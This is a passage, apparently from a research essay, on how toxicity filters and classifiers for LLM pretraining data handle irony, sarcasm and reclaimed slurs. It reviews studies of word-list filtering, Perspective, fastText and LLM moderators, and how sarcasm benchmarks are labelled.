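| Removed | 8% | 21% |

The deleted pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the surviving ones about 430. A long page has more chances to contain a listed word. This is bad for forum threads, where one poster's swearing gets everyone else's comments deleted.

Dodge and colleagues then sorted a random sample of 100,000 deleted pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics. They also estimated each page's dialect with a statistical model trained on 60 million tweets with known locations. The word list had removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. The model's label for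 any single page is unreliable, but labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain so wide a gap.

Reclaimed slurs are part of the explanation, because the list includes a word that Black speakers use among themselves. Dodge and colleagues point out that the word's offensiveness depends on who is speaking, and they recommend against using any word list to filter web text.

A word list would delete a friendly thread full of in-group insults and keep the Millbrook post, which contains no bad words, whether or not its author was serious. It would also keep The Daily Stormer's serious-toned articles, since the site's style guide banned slurs from them. *What's In My Big Data?* reports results consistent with this for C4, which had been filtered with a word list. Its count of offensive vocabulary flagged only 0.01% of C4's documents, compared with 13.8% of OpenWebText's, but its toxicity classifier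 still flagged 5.8% of C4.

### Classifiers and thresholds

Dolma's developers trained two classifiers, one for hate and one for adult content, with fastText, a fast program that judges a text largely by which words it contains. The training examples came from Jigsaw Toxic Comments, a public collection of online comments labeled for abuse. The classifiers score each sentence of a web page separately, and the filter deletes any sentence that scores above the threshold.

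Soldaini and colleagues compared two filter thresholds. A threshold of 0.4 removed 5.5–7.3% of the text. A threshold of 0.0004 removed 29.1–34.9%, because most scores lie close to 0 or 1 and the lower threshold removes text that is even slightly suspect. Small models trained on the more strictly filtered text generally did better on tests, but the developers chose 0.4 because the stricter filter would have left them with fewer than three trillion tokens.

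A filter that deletes single sentences can keep part of a joke but lose the irony. For example, a comment might read, "Everyone from Millbrook should be banned from Ashby. I say this as a man who has lived in Millbrook for forty years." If the classifier flags the first sentence, only the statement about where he lives stays in the corpus. The same can happen to a thread if the filter deletes the mock demand and keeps the replies that play along with it.

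Mendu and colleagues note that most moderation tools work well on single sentences but poorly on long pages such as forum threads. To use Perspective on web pages, they cut each page into 500-character pieces and gave the page the score of its highest-scoring piece. With a threshold of 0.4, 80% of the pages this method flagged were toxic, but it found only 51% of the toxic pages.

Scoring a document by its worst piece also makes longer documents more likely to be flagged. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless posts (an invented figure) and its mistakes are independent. A harmless thread of 40 posts, about the average length on /pol/, then has a 33% chance of containing at least one flagged post (1 − 0.99⁴⁰).

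Mendu and colleagues try to judge a page by its intent instead of its vocabulary. Their long prompt asks GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether a page is safe, discusses a harmful subject neutrally, or promotes harm. It has no category for jokes. On 491 pages that two experts had labelled, 87% of the pages the prompt flagged as harmful were harmful, and it found 79% of the harmful pages. They then trained a smaller classifier on the prompt's answers. Most of the classifier's false alarms were pages that report someone else's hateful words without endorsing them. Sperber and Wilson describe irony in a similar way, as echoing a view while rejecting it, but an ironic speaker gives fewer signs of the rejection than a news report does.

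Some cues that help human readers recognize sarcasm may even make a post look more toxic to a classifier. When Arnett and colleagues ran an existing toxicity classifier on old books and newspapers, it tended to give higher scores to text with many capital letters. Those pages weren't written as jokes, but if the same tendency holds for forum posts, using alternating capitals to mark sarcasm would raise a post's score.

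Developers are unlikely to notice such errors if they check one classifier against another. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024), a guide from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes a classifier trained on 320,000 examples from Jigsaw's collections. Its developers tested it by measuring how closely its scores matched Perspective's on 50,000 web documents. If both classifiers wrongly score a kind of banter as abusive, the shared mistake counts as a success in that test.

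### Why a good filter can be wrong half the time

Hostile documents are rare in a general web corpus, and rarity alone can make a filter's precision poor. In an invented example, a corpus of 1,000,000 documents contains 10,000 that are hostile, 30,000 that are harmless irony and 960,000 that are ordinary.

| | Documents | Share flagged | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 10,000 | 80% | 8,000 | 2,000 |
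| Harmless irony | 30,000 | 10% | 3,000 | 27,000 |
| Ordinary | 960,000 | 0.5% | 4,800 | 955,200 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | 15,800 | 984,200 |

The filter has a precision of 51%, meaning that only 8,000 of the 15,800 documents it removes are hostile. It catches four in five hostile documents and wrongly flags only one in 200 ordinary ones, but ordinary documents outnumber hostile ones by 96 to 1, so even that low error rate removes many of them.

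With the same three rates and the same 30,000 ironic documents, the precision changes with the number of hostile ones:

| Hostile documents per million | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 51% |
| 100,000 | 92% |

A filter that works well on a board like /pol/ could therefore be wrong about most of the pages it flags on the general web. A precision figure applies only to the mixture of documents on which it was measured. Mendu and colleagues deliberately filled their 491 test pages with harmful and borderline cases, so the 87% may not hold on the open web.

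Ironic documents make up 3% of the invented corpus but 19% of what the filter removes. If the filter flagged 40% of the ironic documents instead of 10%, it would remove 12,000 of them, more than the number of hostile documents it catches, and its precision would fall to 32%. It therefore matters a good deal how often real classifiers mistake irony for hostility.

### What the newest corpora do with forums

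The Allen Institute's later corpora no longer include Reddit as a separate source. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists the seven sources in the pretraining mix for Olmo 2, a later family of the institute's models: web pages, code, encyclopedias and four kinds of scientific or mathematical text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the next version, Dolma 3. Common Crawl supplies 76% of its 5.9 trillion tokens and academic PDFs another 14%, with the rest mostly code and mathematics. Dolma 3 has no separate forum source, but forum posts can still get in as ordinary web pages.

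Filtering removed most of those web pages. Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion documents. Rules about web address, length, symbols, repetition and language cut these to 38.8 billion, and deduplication left 9.7 billion. A fastText classifier then scored each document for quality. The developers used chatbot conversations and answers from ELI5, a subreddit where people explain difficult things in simple terms, as its examples of good text, and a sample of ordinary web pages as its examples of bad text. They sorted the documents by topic, dropped low scorers and repeated the highest scorers up to seven times. About 3.2 billion web documents reached the final mix, or one for every 80 at the start.

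The steps that Ettinger and colleagues list for filtering web text do not include a toxicity classifier. A page of one-line jokes could still be removed as low-quality text, because it looks nothing like a careful explanation or a chatbot's answer. Nobody has published how such pages score, but many are probably removed this way without ever being rated as hateful.

Reddit does come back in midtraining, a short stage after the main pretraining run in which the model learns from 100 billion tokens of selected text. The developers picked subreddits on academic subjects and had GPT-4o mini rewrite posts and their replies as multiple-choice questions, which keeps the facts users shared but not the way they talked to each other. These questions make up 5.9% of the midtraining text.

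Quality filters can also unintentionally change the balance between kinds of writing. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, sorted web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats and found that two popular quality filters shifted the proportions of both. Forums are hard to track even with these labels, because the language model that assigned them could not reliably distinguish a discussion forum from the comment section under an article, so Wettig and colleagues merged the two.

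Some indirect evidence suggests that the choice of web corpus affects how much in-group language a model is trained on. *SLAyiNG* (Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 3,405 real sentences containing queer slang. Small models whose training mix included a Common Crawl corpus generally predicted these sentences better than models whose mix included FineWeb. The result concerns slang rather than irony, and it does not show which filtering step made the difference.

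### What nobody counts

These corpus studies report toxicity, hate, adult content, topic or format, but none measures irony, so they provide no figure to compare with the 30,000 ironic documents in the worked example. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) proposes a standard report card for training corpora. This would be an improvement, but the card would show the distribution of safety scores and the frequency of harmful phrases, and an ironic post containing a harmful phrase would be counted the same way as a sincere one.

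It is hard to estimate how much ironic speech reaches training data, partly because labelling irony takes a lot of work. Annotators often need the surrounding thread, as Wallace's students did when they labelled Reddit comments, and corpora such as Dolma have already separated comments from their threads. Researchers should still be able to make a rough estimate for a few large forums by sampling posts before they are separated.

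Commercial laboratories publish even less. In 2024 Soldaini and colleagues wrote that the developers of GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Claude had disclosed little or nothing about their training data, in some cases not even its size. When a company gives a figure, it is usually a single percentage, such as DeepMind's 0.8% for Gopher. *BeanCounter* (2024) notes that the developers of Meta's Llama models labelled 0.2% of their documents as toxic. To learn what happened to ironic posts, an outsider would also need the classifier, its threshold and a sample of the deleted text.

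Dodge and colleagues could audit C4 because its makers had published the scripts for building it. Running the scripts cost thousands of dollars but produced a version that still contained the pages the filters had removed. Outsiders cannot do the same for a corpus if the method for building it is secret.

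## Do toxicity classifiers tell joking from hostility?

Toxicity classifiers don't reliably tell joking from hostility, and they make errors in both directions. Small classifiers trained on labelled hate speech tend to miss hostile sarcasm. Large language models given only a definition of hate speech catch more hostile sarcasm, but they also flag harmless sarcasm, more than half of it in one test. Nearly every system researchers have tried has trouble with friendly uses of slurs. The worked example on rare hostility assumed a hypothetical filter that removed 10% of the harmless irony. Some measured rates are higher and others lower.

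### Sarcasm with and without hatred

To measure how sarcasm affects a hate speech detector, researchers need posts labelled for both sarcasm and hate speech. Metin and Keküllüoğlu (2026), in *SarcasTraps*, collected 479 entries from Ekşi Sözlük ("Sour Dictionary"), a large Turkish site where users write short entries under a shared title. They searched for titles about Greeks, Jews and Israel, and refugees, and picked those likely to attract hostility, so a title about an influx of Syrians could qualify but one about Syrian cuisine would not.

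Three native speakers, two of them the researchers themselves, labelled each entry for sarcasm and for hate. For sarcastic entries, they worked out what the writer meant and then judged whether that meaning was hostile to a group. One user, responding to a title about whether Freemasons or Jews rule the world, answered that minibus and taxi drivers do, which the annotators marked as sarcastic and harmless. They marked another entry, which professed sympathy for war-weary Syrians at a beach, as sarcastic and hateful because they took the sympathy for mockery. The labels record perceived sarcasm, since nobody asked the writers what they meant.

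| | Sarcastic | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 94 | 154 |
| Harmless | 107 | 124 |

Metin and Keküllüoğlu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. Alpha was 0.755 for hate and 0.659 for sarcasm. The annotators then discussed their disagreements and settled all but five entries, which they decided by majority vote.

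The researchers tested six systems. Four were fine-tuned classifiers, which are small language models given further training on labelled examples. The researchers made these by training two models, BERTurk and XLM-RoBERTa, separately on each of two existing Turkish hate speech datasets. The other two systems, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, were general-purpose models that received a definition of hate speech but no training examples.

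| | Precision, plain | Precision, sarcastic | Recall, plain | Recall, sarcastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifiers (range of four) | 0.838–0.898 | 0.509–0.746 | 0.655–0.818 | 0.294–0.404 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.826 | 0.566 | 0.987 | 0.819 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.744 | 0.526 | 0.981 | 0.755 |

The fine-tuned classifiers found most of the plain hatred but only about a third of the sarcastic hatred. All four missed the same 41 of the 94 hateful sarcastic entries. The researchers trained each classifier five times from different random starting points, and all 20 resulting versions missed the same 23 entries, so chance differences in training do not explain those misses. Many of the missed entries were mock praise, apparent approval or veiled threats.

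GPT-4.1 still caught 77 of the 94 hateful sarcastic entries (82%), but it raised many false alarms, which can be calculated from the table. Among the plain entries, it caught 152 of the 154 hateful ones (98.7%). These made up 82.6% of everything it flagged, so it flagged 184 entries, 32 of them harmless. Among the sarcastic entries, hateful ones made up only 56.6% of its flags, so it flagged 136 entries, 59 of them harmless.

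| False alarms | Harmless plain entries (124) | Harmless sarcastic entries (107) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 32 (26%) | 59 (55%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52 (42%) | 64 (60%) |

These counts fit one that Metin and Keküllüoğlu give directly. At least one of the two models wrongly flagged 77 of the harmless sarcastic entries, and both flagged 46 (59 + 64 − 46 = 77). Many of these were sarcastic political comments that criticised somebody without attacking a group. The fine-tuned classifiers made far fewer such mistakes. Their average scores imply false-alarm rates of roughly 10–20% on harmless plain entries and 9–27% on harmless sarcastic ones.

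Precision can also fall because a smaller share of a test's entries are hateful. Hateful entries make up 55% of the plain group and 47% of the sarcastic group, but this explains only a small part of GPT-4.1's drop in precision. If its recall and 26% false-alarm rate on the plain entries had held for the sarcastic ones, its precision there would have been about 0.77 instead of 0.566.

A program that flagged every sarcastic entry as hateful would have a precision of 47%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.64. GPT-4.1 had an F1 of 0.67 and Llama-3.3-70B had 0.62, so by this measure neither model did much better than that program.

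I would not assume the 55% holds for the open web. It comes from one language and three sensitive subjects, and with only 107 entries, statistical uncertainty alone gives a range of about 46% to 64%. The models would presumably flag jokes about parking less often than jokes about refugees. When only one phrase in a long entry was hateful or sarcastic, the researchers kept that phrase and dropped the rest, which may have removed clues. The models are also old. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, and Llama-3.3-70B dates from 2024.

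### Friendly insults and reclaimed slurs

In-group joking uses rude words with friendly intent, the reverse of sarcasm, which hides hostility behind polite words. Most research on how classifiers handle in-group joking concerns reclaimed slurs and related slang. Members of the targeted group use reclaimed slurs among themselves in a friendly or proud sense.

Veloso and colleagues also ran two classifiers on the 3,405 sentences of queer slang used earlier to compare training mixes. Annotators had judged every sentence harmless, so every flag was a false alarm. At a threshold of 0.5, the fastText hate filter from the Dolma corpus flagged 7.81% of the sentences, or about 266. A version of HateBERT trained on ToxiGen, a machine-generated collection of subtle hate speech, flagged 31.16%, or about 1,061. Dolma's developers deleted text that scored above 0.4, so their filter would have removed at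 least as many of these sentences as it flagged in this test.

Sentences with reclaimed slurs scored highest, but some slang without any slur scored equally high, such as "throw shade" (insult someone subtly) and "drag family". Both are drag slang, which has historical ties to African-American and Latine communities. HateBERT also gave a high score to a compliment built on a vulgar word for women, probably because it scored the word by its usual sense.

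The gap between 7.81% and 31.16% doesn't show that the Dolma filter is the better classifier. The collection contains no hostile sentences, so it can't show how much real hatred either classifier misses, and one that flags very little will always look good on harmless text. One researcher labelled most of the sentences, and 33 volunteers checked a sample of about 12%. The volunteers agreed fairly well with her about which sentences were harmful, but poorly about whether the author belonged to the group.

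That last disagreement matters because the author's identity often decides whether a slur is friendly. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), whose initials stand for "if you know, you know", studied it directly. The study used 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, an anti-gay slur that the paper calls the f-word, and the b-word for women. Black, LGBTQIA+ and female annotators judged posts containing a slur that their own community had reclaimed.

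Annotators from the same community hardly agreed. Krippendorff's alpha, averaged over the questions, was 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.21 for the b-word; researchers usually regard 0.80 as high. Annotators agreed most on whether a use was derogatory (0.19 to 0.33) and less on whether it was reclaimed. Two of them gave opposite labels to a tweet joking that women "want a lemonade moment", because one recognised a reference to Beyoncé and the other thought it was nonsense.

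The annotators saw only the text of each post, so Chance and colleagues asked them whether a moderation system should report it as hate speech if the writer belonged to the group, and whether it should if the writer did not. The researchers then compared the share of annotators who answered yes with the post's "identity attack" score from Perspective. The table gives the average gap between the two, so a lower number means Perspective was closer to the annotators.

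| Slur | Gap if the author is an outsider | Gap if the author is an insider |
|---|---|---|
| n-word | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| f-word | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| b-word | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| All three | 0.22 | 0.30 |

Overall, Perspective's scores fit the reading in which an outsider wrote the post, but only because of the n-word. For the other two slurs together, the average gaps are nearly the same, at about 0.25 for insiders and 0.26 for outsiders. No post containing the n-word scored below 0.40, whoever might have written it.

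The comparison also treats Perspective's score as a probability. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, a critical history of the tool, that its scores don't correspond to probabilities, so the exact size of the gaps means little.

Chance and colleagues recruited a small, unusual sample through networks for Black, queer and female AI researchers. Fifty-four people answered the first survey and 21 finished the task, so each slur had six to nine annotators. The researchers do not claim that these people represent their communities, and their argument does not depend on it, because even people with similar education and professional interests read the same slurs differently.

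Much of the method came from an earlier study by Dorn and colleagues (2024), which asked annotators to judge uses of queer slurs by insiders and outsiders. According to Veloso and colleagues, the annotators considered insiders' uses far less likely to be harmful than outsiders'. The automated detectors of the time still flagged insiders' uses disproportionately. Those detectors are now outdated, but the 2026 results for the n-word show that the problem persists.

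### Why the errors happen

A classifier learns which features of a text go with an abusive label, and the easiest features to learn are words. In early tests of Perspective by Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs it, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. In the posts that Chance and colleagues collected, Perspective gave a high score to a remark about smoking twenty cigarettes at once, because the British word for cigarettes is also a slur. It also gave a high score to a string of slurs written in a mock-stupid voice to ridicule people who think acting like a Nazi makes them quirky. Most annotators did not want that post reported if its author belonged to the targeted group. The post is close to the kind of joke that Herbert Clark and Richard Gerrig's pretence theory describes, but Perspective scored it as if the writer were speaking in their own voice.

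Classifiers also miss hostility because they depend on words. Mock praise contains no rude words, so a classifier trained mainly on direct insults has nothing to detect.

Classifiers can score well on some test collections by relying on particular words. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 19 teams built systems to recognise reclaimed slurs in Italian, Spanish and English posts. In the Italian test posts, three forms of one slur occurred 61 times and were reclaimed every time. The word "trans" occurred 456 times, and only five of those posts counted as reclaimed. A system could therefore do well by memorising a list of words. The best Italian system reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two labels) of 0.90. In English, where the words were less predictive and annotators rarely agreed, the best system reached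 0.64. A program that never labelled a slur as reclaimed would get about 0.48.

Training labels are another source of error. Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues found that its instructions let annotators apply the label for either rudeness or the expected effect alone. An insult between friends is rude but doesn't make anyone leave, and on 4chan it may make a regular feel at home. In-group joking would therefore often fall outside the public definition but be labeled toxic in the classifier's training data.

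Jigsaw did not document who those annotators were, so Perspective's errors can't be traced with certainty to annotators unfamiliar with the forums. The general risk, as in the Ashby example, is that annotators who haven't seen the thread take a parody for a demand and the classifier learns their mistake.

Even with perfect labels, a classifier would lack the context that forum regulars use to recognize a joke. Perspective gives a short text the same score regardless of who wrote it, who it addresses or what it replies to. According to research that Hartmann and colleagues cite, it also scored only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit missing from its published documentation. An 800-character rant about Millbrook drivers that ends with an obvious punchline would get a score based only on the part before the joke.

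Classifiers also confuse using words with mentioning them. Someone who writes "Everyone from Millbrook should be banned from Ashby" is making a demand, while someone who writes "My uncle thinks everyone from Millbrook should be banned from Ashby, and I am ashamed of him" mentions that demand to reject it. A classifier that reacts to the words of the demand may flag both. Hartmann and colleagues point to a 2024 study by Gligorić and colleagues, in which classifiers labelled counterspeech as hateful. Counterspeech answers hatred, so it often has to repeat some of it. Mendu and colleagues' web filter made a similar mistake with pages that reported other people's hateful words, and Perspective scored a paraphrased lyric by the rapper Noname as an attack.

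Quotation is easier for a classifier to detect than irony, because it usually comes with a name, a verb of saying or inverted commas. On Sperber and Wilson's echo theory, irony also mentions a view, but without these markers. A classifier that already struggles with "My uncle thinks" therefore has little chance with a deadpan post that doesn't attribute the view to anyone.

### The end of Perspective and the systems replacing it

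Many of the figures above depend on Perspective, a free service that Google launched in 2017. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, it will run until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to another tool. At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day, and publishers including The New York Times used it to moderate comments.

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. In 29 of them it filtered pretraining data, and in 61 it graded language models or other systems. Using Perspective for both purposes can hide its errors. Suppose it deletes friendly uses of slurs from a corpus, and a model trained on what remains never produces any. Perspective's scores for that model will not reveal the loss, because Perspective rated the deleted text as toxic.

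Jigsaw also retrained the model, sometimes without announcing it. When another team rescored the test prompts from Gehman and colleagues' *RealToxicityPrompts* with a later version, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 moved the other way, which roughly halved the number counted as toxic. Perspective figures from different years, such as those for OpenWebText and for /pol/, are therefore hard to compare. After the shutdown, nobody will be able to rescore the texts with Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues have published scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 collections to preserve some record.

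Platforms are replacing Perspective with language models that apply a written policy. In autumn 2026, Chance and Chang tested eight such systems on the same 300 posts with slurs for *Policy Over Purpose*. Four were built for moderation: OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Meta's LlamaGuard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute's WildGuard. The others were the general-purpose models GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat. Each system classified each slur as reclaimed or derogatory, and the researchers compared its answer with that of the majority of the human annotators.

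Agreement was close to chance, with the systems scoring between −0.10 and 0.30 over all three slurs on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Nearly all of them scored below zero on the n-word. The majority judged about 59% of the posts to be reclaimed, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would be right that often. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation beat that, and only after the researchers had added definitions to their instructions. Systems built for moderation did not consistently do better or worse than the others. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post, but it is designed to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, and these posts were not requests.

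These poor results are partly due to unreliable labels. When Chance and colleagues merged the two kinds of reclaimed use into one label, agreement between their annotators was 0.096 for the f-word, 0.211 for the b-word and −0.025 for the n-word, which is no better than chance. A majority vote among annotators who agree that little is close to random, so even an ideal reader could not reliably match it. The test therefore can't measure how well these systems read the n-word. It gives better evidence on the b-word, where annotators agreed a little more and the systems did best.

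The evidence that systems treat friendly and hostile uses alike is stronger, because it doesn't depend on matching the annotators' vote exactly. LlamaGuard 3 put both reclaimed and derogatory posts mostly in its hate category, and flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and f-word at high rates. Omni-Moderation often gave high harassment scores to posts that most annotators considered reclaimed, and scores near zero to many derogatory uses of the b-word.

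Newer models do well on ordinary forum posts. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight language models with human labels on 766 Reddit posts from communities that discuss or argue about AI. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini agreed best with the humans, with a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.79, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 5% of the harmless posts. GPT-5-mini caught 98% of the toxic posts, but half of its flags were false alarms.

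| | Text | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | Harmless Reddit posts on AI | about 5% |
| Dolma hate filter | Harmless queer slang | 7.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | Harmless plain Turkish entries | 26% |
| HateBERT (ToxiGen) | Harmless queer slang | 31% |
| GPT-4.1 | Harmless sarcastic Turkish entries | 55% |

The rows differ in language, subject and definition of harm, so they don't rank the systems. They suggest that a good result on ordinary posts is a poor guide to results on jokes. Zhang and colleagues did not label irony, and none of these studies tested the strongest models available in late 2026 on sarcastic or reclaimed speech. Those models may do considerably better than GPT-4.1 did, which would be easy to test because Metin and Keküllüoğlu share their entries with academic researchers on request.

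### Attempts at repair

In its Italian and Spanish rounds, the MultiPRIDE contest supplied some of the context that classifiers may be missing by giving teams the short biography from each author's profile. A biography that mentions being gay, for instance, could help a system decide whether a slur is friendly. Of the 24 systems that ran both with and without biographies, 15 did worse with them. The largest gain in macro-F1 was about 0.03 and the largest loss was about 0.15.

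The teams suggested that many biographies add noise because they contain only something like "Music lover" or "Madrid", and that in a short post the extra text can drown out the useful words. Ferrando and colleagues had expected better results, since context had brought large gains in an earlier contest in the same series, on a different task. A biography is also weak context for a joke, because it describes the author in general and leaves out what the joke was answering. The thread would be more useful, but the contest did not supply it. Metin and Keküllüoğlu's fine-tuned classifiers were given each entry's title and still missed most of the sarcastic hatred. The two researchers leave it to future work to test whether more of the discussion would help.

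Giving a classifier information about the speaker creates other problems. A system that excuses a slur when the author is gay or Black has to know who is gay or Black, and Hartmann and colleagues warn that this would mean holding more personal data about people already at risk. The system would also excuse anyone who falsely claims to belong to the group. On a forum like 4chan, nearly everyone is anonymous, so this information would not be available.

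A simpler fix is to explain the distinction to the classifier. Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the instructions of the systems that allowed it. F1 rose by between 0.11 and 0.27 for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation, ShieldGemma and Gemma 2, but fell for Llama 3 and WildChat. ShieldGemma's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64 after the researchers told it that reclaimed language does not break the policy. However, its average score fell not only for reclaimed posts, by 0.13, but also for derogatory ones, by 0.06. It had become more lenient overall, which helps a system that flags too much but also makes it miss more derogatory posts.

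The models' explanations changed in a similar way. Before the definitions were added, the explanations mentioned features of the post, such as emoji or an affectionate tone. Afterwards they repeated words from the definitions ("camaraderie", "pride", "low opinion"), whichever answer the model gave. Definitions seem to teach a model what a reclaimed slur is without helping it identify one.

Cabrera, Lei and Ortega (2025), in *Transfer Learning via Lexical Relatedness*, tried training a classifier on sarcasm first. They reasoned that sarcasm and implicit hatred, which is hatred expressed without openly abusive words, both hide the writer's meaning, and that labelled sarcasm is easier to find. They trained a small model on about 104,000 Reddit comments labelled for sarcasm, then on implicit hatred, and finally on a mixed collection called ETHOS. Recall on ETHOS was 9.7% higher, and F1 6% higher,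 than for a version that skipped the sarcasm.

But ETHOS has only 998 comments, and the result was different for implicit hatred alone. Precision rose by about 8% but recall fell by 7.4%, apparently because the model had become less likely to flag anything. Fine-tuned classifiers already missed most of the sarcastic hatred in the Turkish test, so this fix may worsen their main weakness. A simpler version, in which the model learned only to separate sarcastic from non-sarcastic text, reached 92% precision on hate speech but did much worse on a separate collection. Cabrera and colleagues did not measure false alarms on harmless sarcasm, which would be the most important test for a filter used on forum text.

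### Whose reading counts

These fixes all aim for a correct label, but Chance and colleagues object that reclaimed slurs may not have one. In their interviews, people's views of a slur depended on their families, where they grew up and how others had used the word against them. They argue that this disagreement is information about the community, which a single label discards.

Suppose exactly half of a community would want a certain post reported, and researchers label it by asking six members chosen at random. A majority will vote to report it 34% of the time, a majority will vote to leave it 34% of the time, and the rest will be ties. A single label would therefore mostly reflect which members were asked, even though it would look like a fact about the post.

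Hartmann and colleagues therefore want a classifier's score to reflect how many people would object, with a record of how groups differ. A post that four in ten readers would report would score 0.4, so a developer could see disagreement that a yes-or-no label would hide. But neither they nor Chance and colleagues trained a classifier this way, so its effect on false alarms for ironic speech is unknown. A data filter also still has to keep or delete each document, so someone has to decide how many objections are enough to delete it and whose objections to count.

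People agree much more often about toxicity in general. In *TOXIFRENCH* (Delaval, Yang and colleagues, 2025), two annotators judged 500 short comments from a large French forum without seeing the threads, and they agreed about 90% of the time. When one of them labelled the comments again, 97–98% of the labels stayed the same. Delaval and colleagues conclude that no classifier can be expected to do much better than 90% on their data, and the best existing model in their comparison, GPT-4o-mini, reached 87%. So the objection is strongest for reclaimed slurs and much weaker for most forum abuse.

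Some disagreement also comes from unclear questions, which researchers can fix. After Veloso and colleagues discussed their differences and rewrote their guidelines, pairwise agreement on whether a sentence was harmful rose from 78% to 88%. Chance and colleagues gave their annotators no training, reasoning that people from AI research already understood the task. Some annotators struggled when the b-word referred to a dog or when a post contained slurs aimed at other groups. Clearer instructions might have raised their very low agreement scores somewhat. But guidelines can also produce agreement by deciding contested cases in advance, so that annotators agree about the guidelines rather than the post.

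The objection also mixes two different questions. Whether a community wants a word reported depends only on its members' opinions, so when they are split, the correct answer is that they are split. Whether the author of the Millbrook post meant it depends on what one person intended, and readers who disagree about it are mostly guessing. Averaging their guesses gives a fair measure of how the post comes across to strangers, which may be enough for deciding what to remove from a public page. But a classifier can't learn from that average whether the writer was joking, and neither can a model trained on the classifier's choices.

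## How well do language models detect sarcasm?

A model's score on a sarcasm test depends heavily on who labelled the texts. In a 2022 contest where writers labelled their own texts, the best system did about as well as a majority vote of five human readers, and neither did very well. General-purpose models tested since then get roughly 60–80% of yes-or-no judgments right, depending on the dataset and method, and do much worse when they have to name the type of sarcasm. Nearly all of these tests use fairly mild sarcasm, so they are only indirect evidence of how well models detect ironic transgressive speech.

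### Tags, authors and readers

The easiest way to label sarcasm is to use the tags that writers add themselves. *A Large Self-Annotated Corpus for Sarcasm* (Khodak, Saunshi and Vodrahalli, 2017) introduced the Self-Annotated Reddit Corpus (SARC), a collection of 533 million Reddit comments in which a comment counts as sarcastic if it ends in "/s". The corpus includes only comments by people who had already used the tag, since others might not know it. About 1.3 million comments, or 0.25%, counted as sarcastic.

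They then read 500 tagged and 500 untagged comments in their threads. Only 1% of the tagged comments were not sarcastic, but 2% of the untagged ones clearly were. Untagged comments outnumber tagged ones by about 400 to 1, and 2% of 532 million untagged comments is more than 10 million, so there would be about eight untagged sarcastic comments for every tagged one. The 2% comes from just ten comments, so the true ratio could easily be four or fourteen, but either way most sarcasm is untagged.

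*Representing Social Media Users for Sarcasm Detection* (2018) points out that people tag a comment as sarcastic when they think readers might otherwise misunderstand it. Tagged comments therefore tend to leave out obvious sarcasm, which doesn't need a tag, and deadpan jokes, whose writers don't want one.

A second method is to ask people which of their own posts are sarcastic. For *iSarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy (2019) had Twitter users submit links to one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets of their own, explain why the first was sarcastic, and rewrite it to say the same thing plainly. The dataset has 4,484 tweets, 777 of them sarcastic. None contains #sarcasm or the other hashtags that earlier researchers had relied on.

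A linguist read the users' explanations and removed any tweet they had labelled sarcastic if its explanation was unclear or unjustified. Users had submitted 1,236 sarcastic tweets and 3,708 non-sarcastic ones. The final collection left out 459 of the sarcastic tweets (37%) but only one of the others, so the linguist's review probably accounts for nearly all of the missing sarcastic tweets.

The third method is to show texts to outsiders and take a majority vote. This records perceived sarcasm, which can differ sharply from what the author signalled. In an older collection named after Ellen Riloff, annotators judged tweets after the researchers had removed the sarcasm hashtags. Oprea and Magdy could still retrieve 831 tweets that had originally carried such a hashtag, and the annotators had labelled 486 of them (58%) not sarcastic.

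Someone might post "Everyone from Millbrook should be banned from Ashby. No exceptions." without a sarcasm tag, either to parody a neighbour's rant or to answer a dare.

| Who decides | Parody | Dare, with no opinion behind it |
|---|---|---|
| The "/s" tag | Not sarcastic | Not sarcastic |
| The author, who must explain the sarcasm | Sarcastic | Probably thrown out |
| Three strangers who see only the post | Whatever two of them guess | The same guess |

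The parodist can explain the joke and state its plain meaning ("Stop moaning about the car park"). The person answering the dare has no plain meaning to give, so the linguist would probably reject the explanation. The tag scheme would label a sincere post sarcastic if its author added "/s" as an excuse. A model's answer to this post could therefore be right in one benchmark and wrong in another.

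### Good scores on the wrong question

Around 2019, sarcasm detection looked fairly successful. Oprea and Magdy reproduced the published scores of the leading programs, which were small neural networks, and then tested the programs on tweets that their writers had labelled as sarcastic or not.

| Collection | Source of the labels | Best program's F1 |
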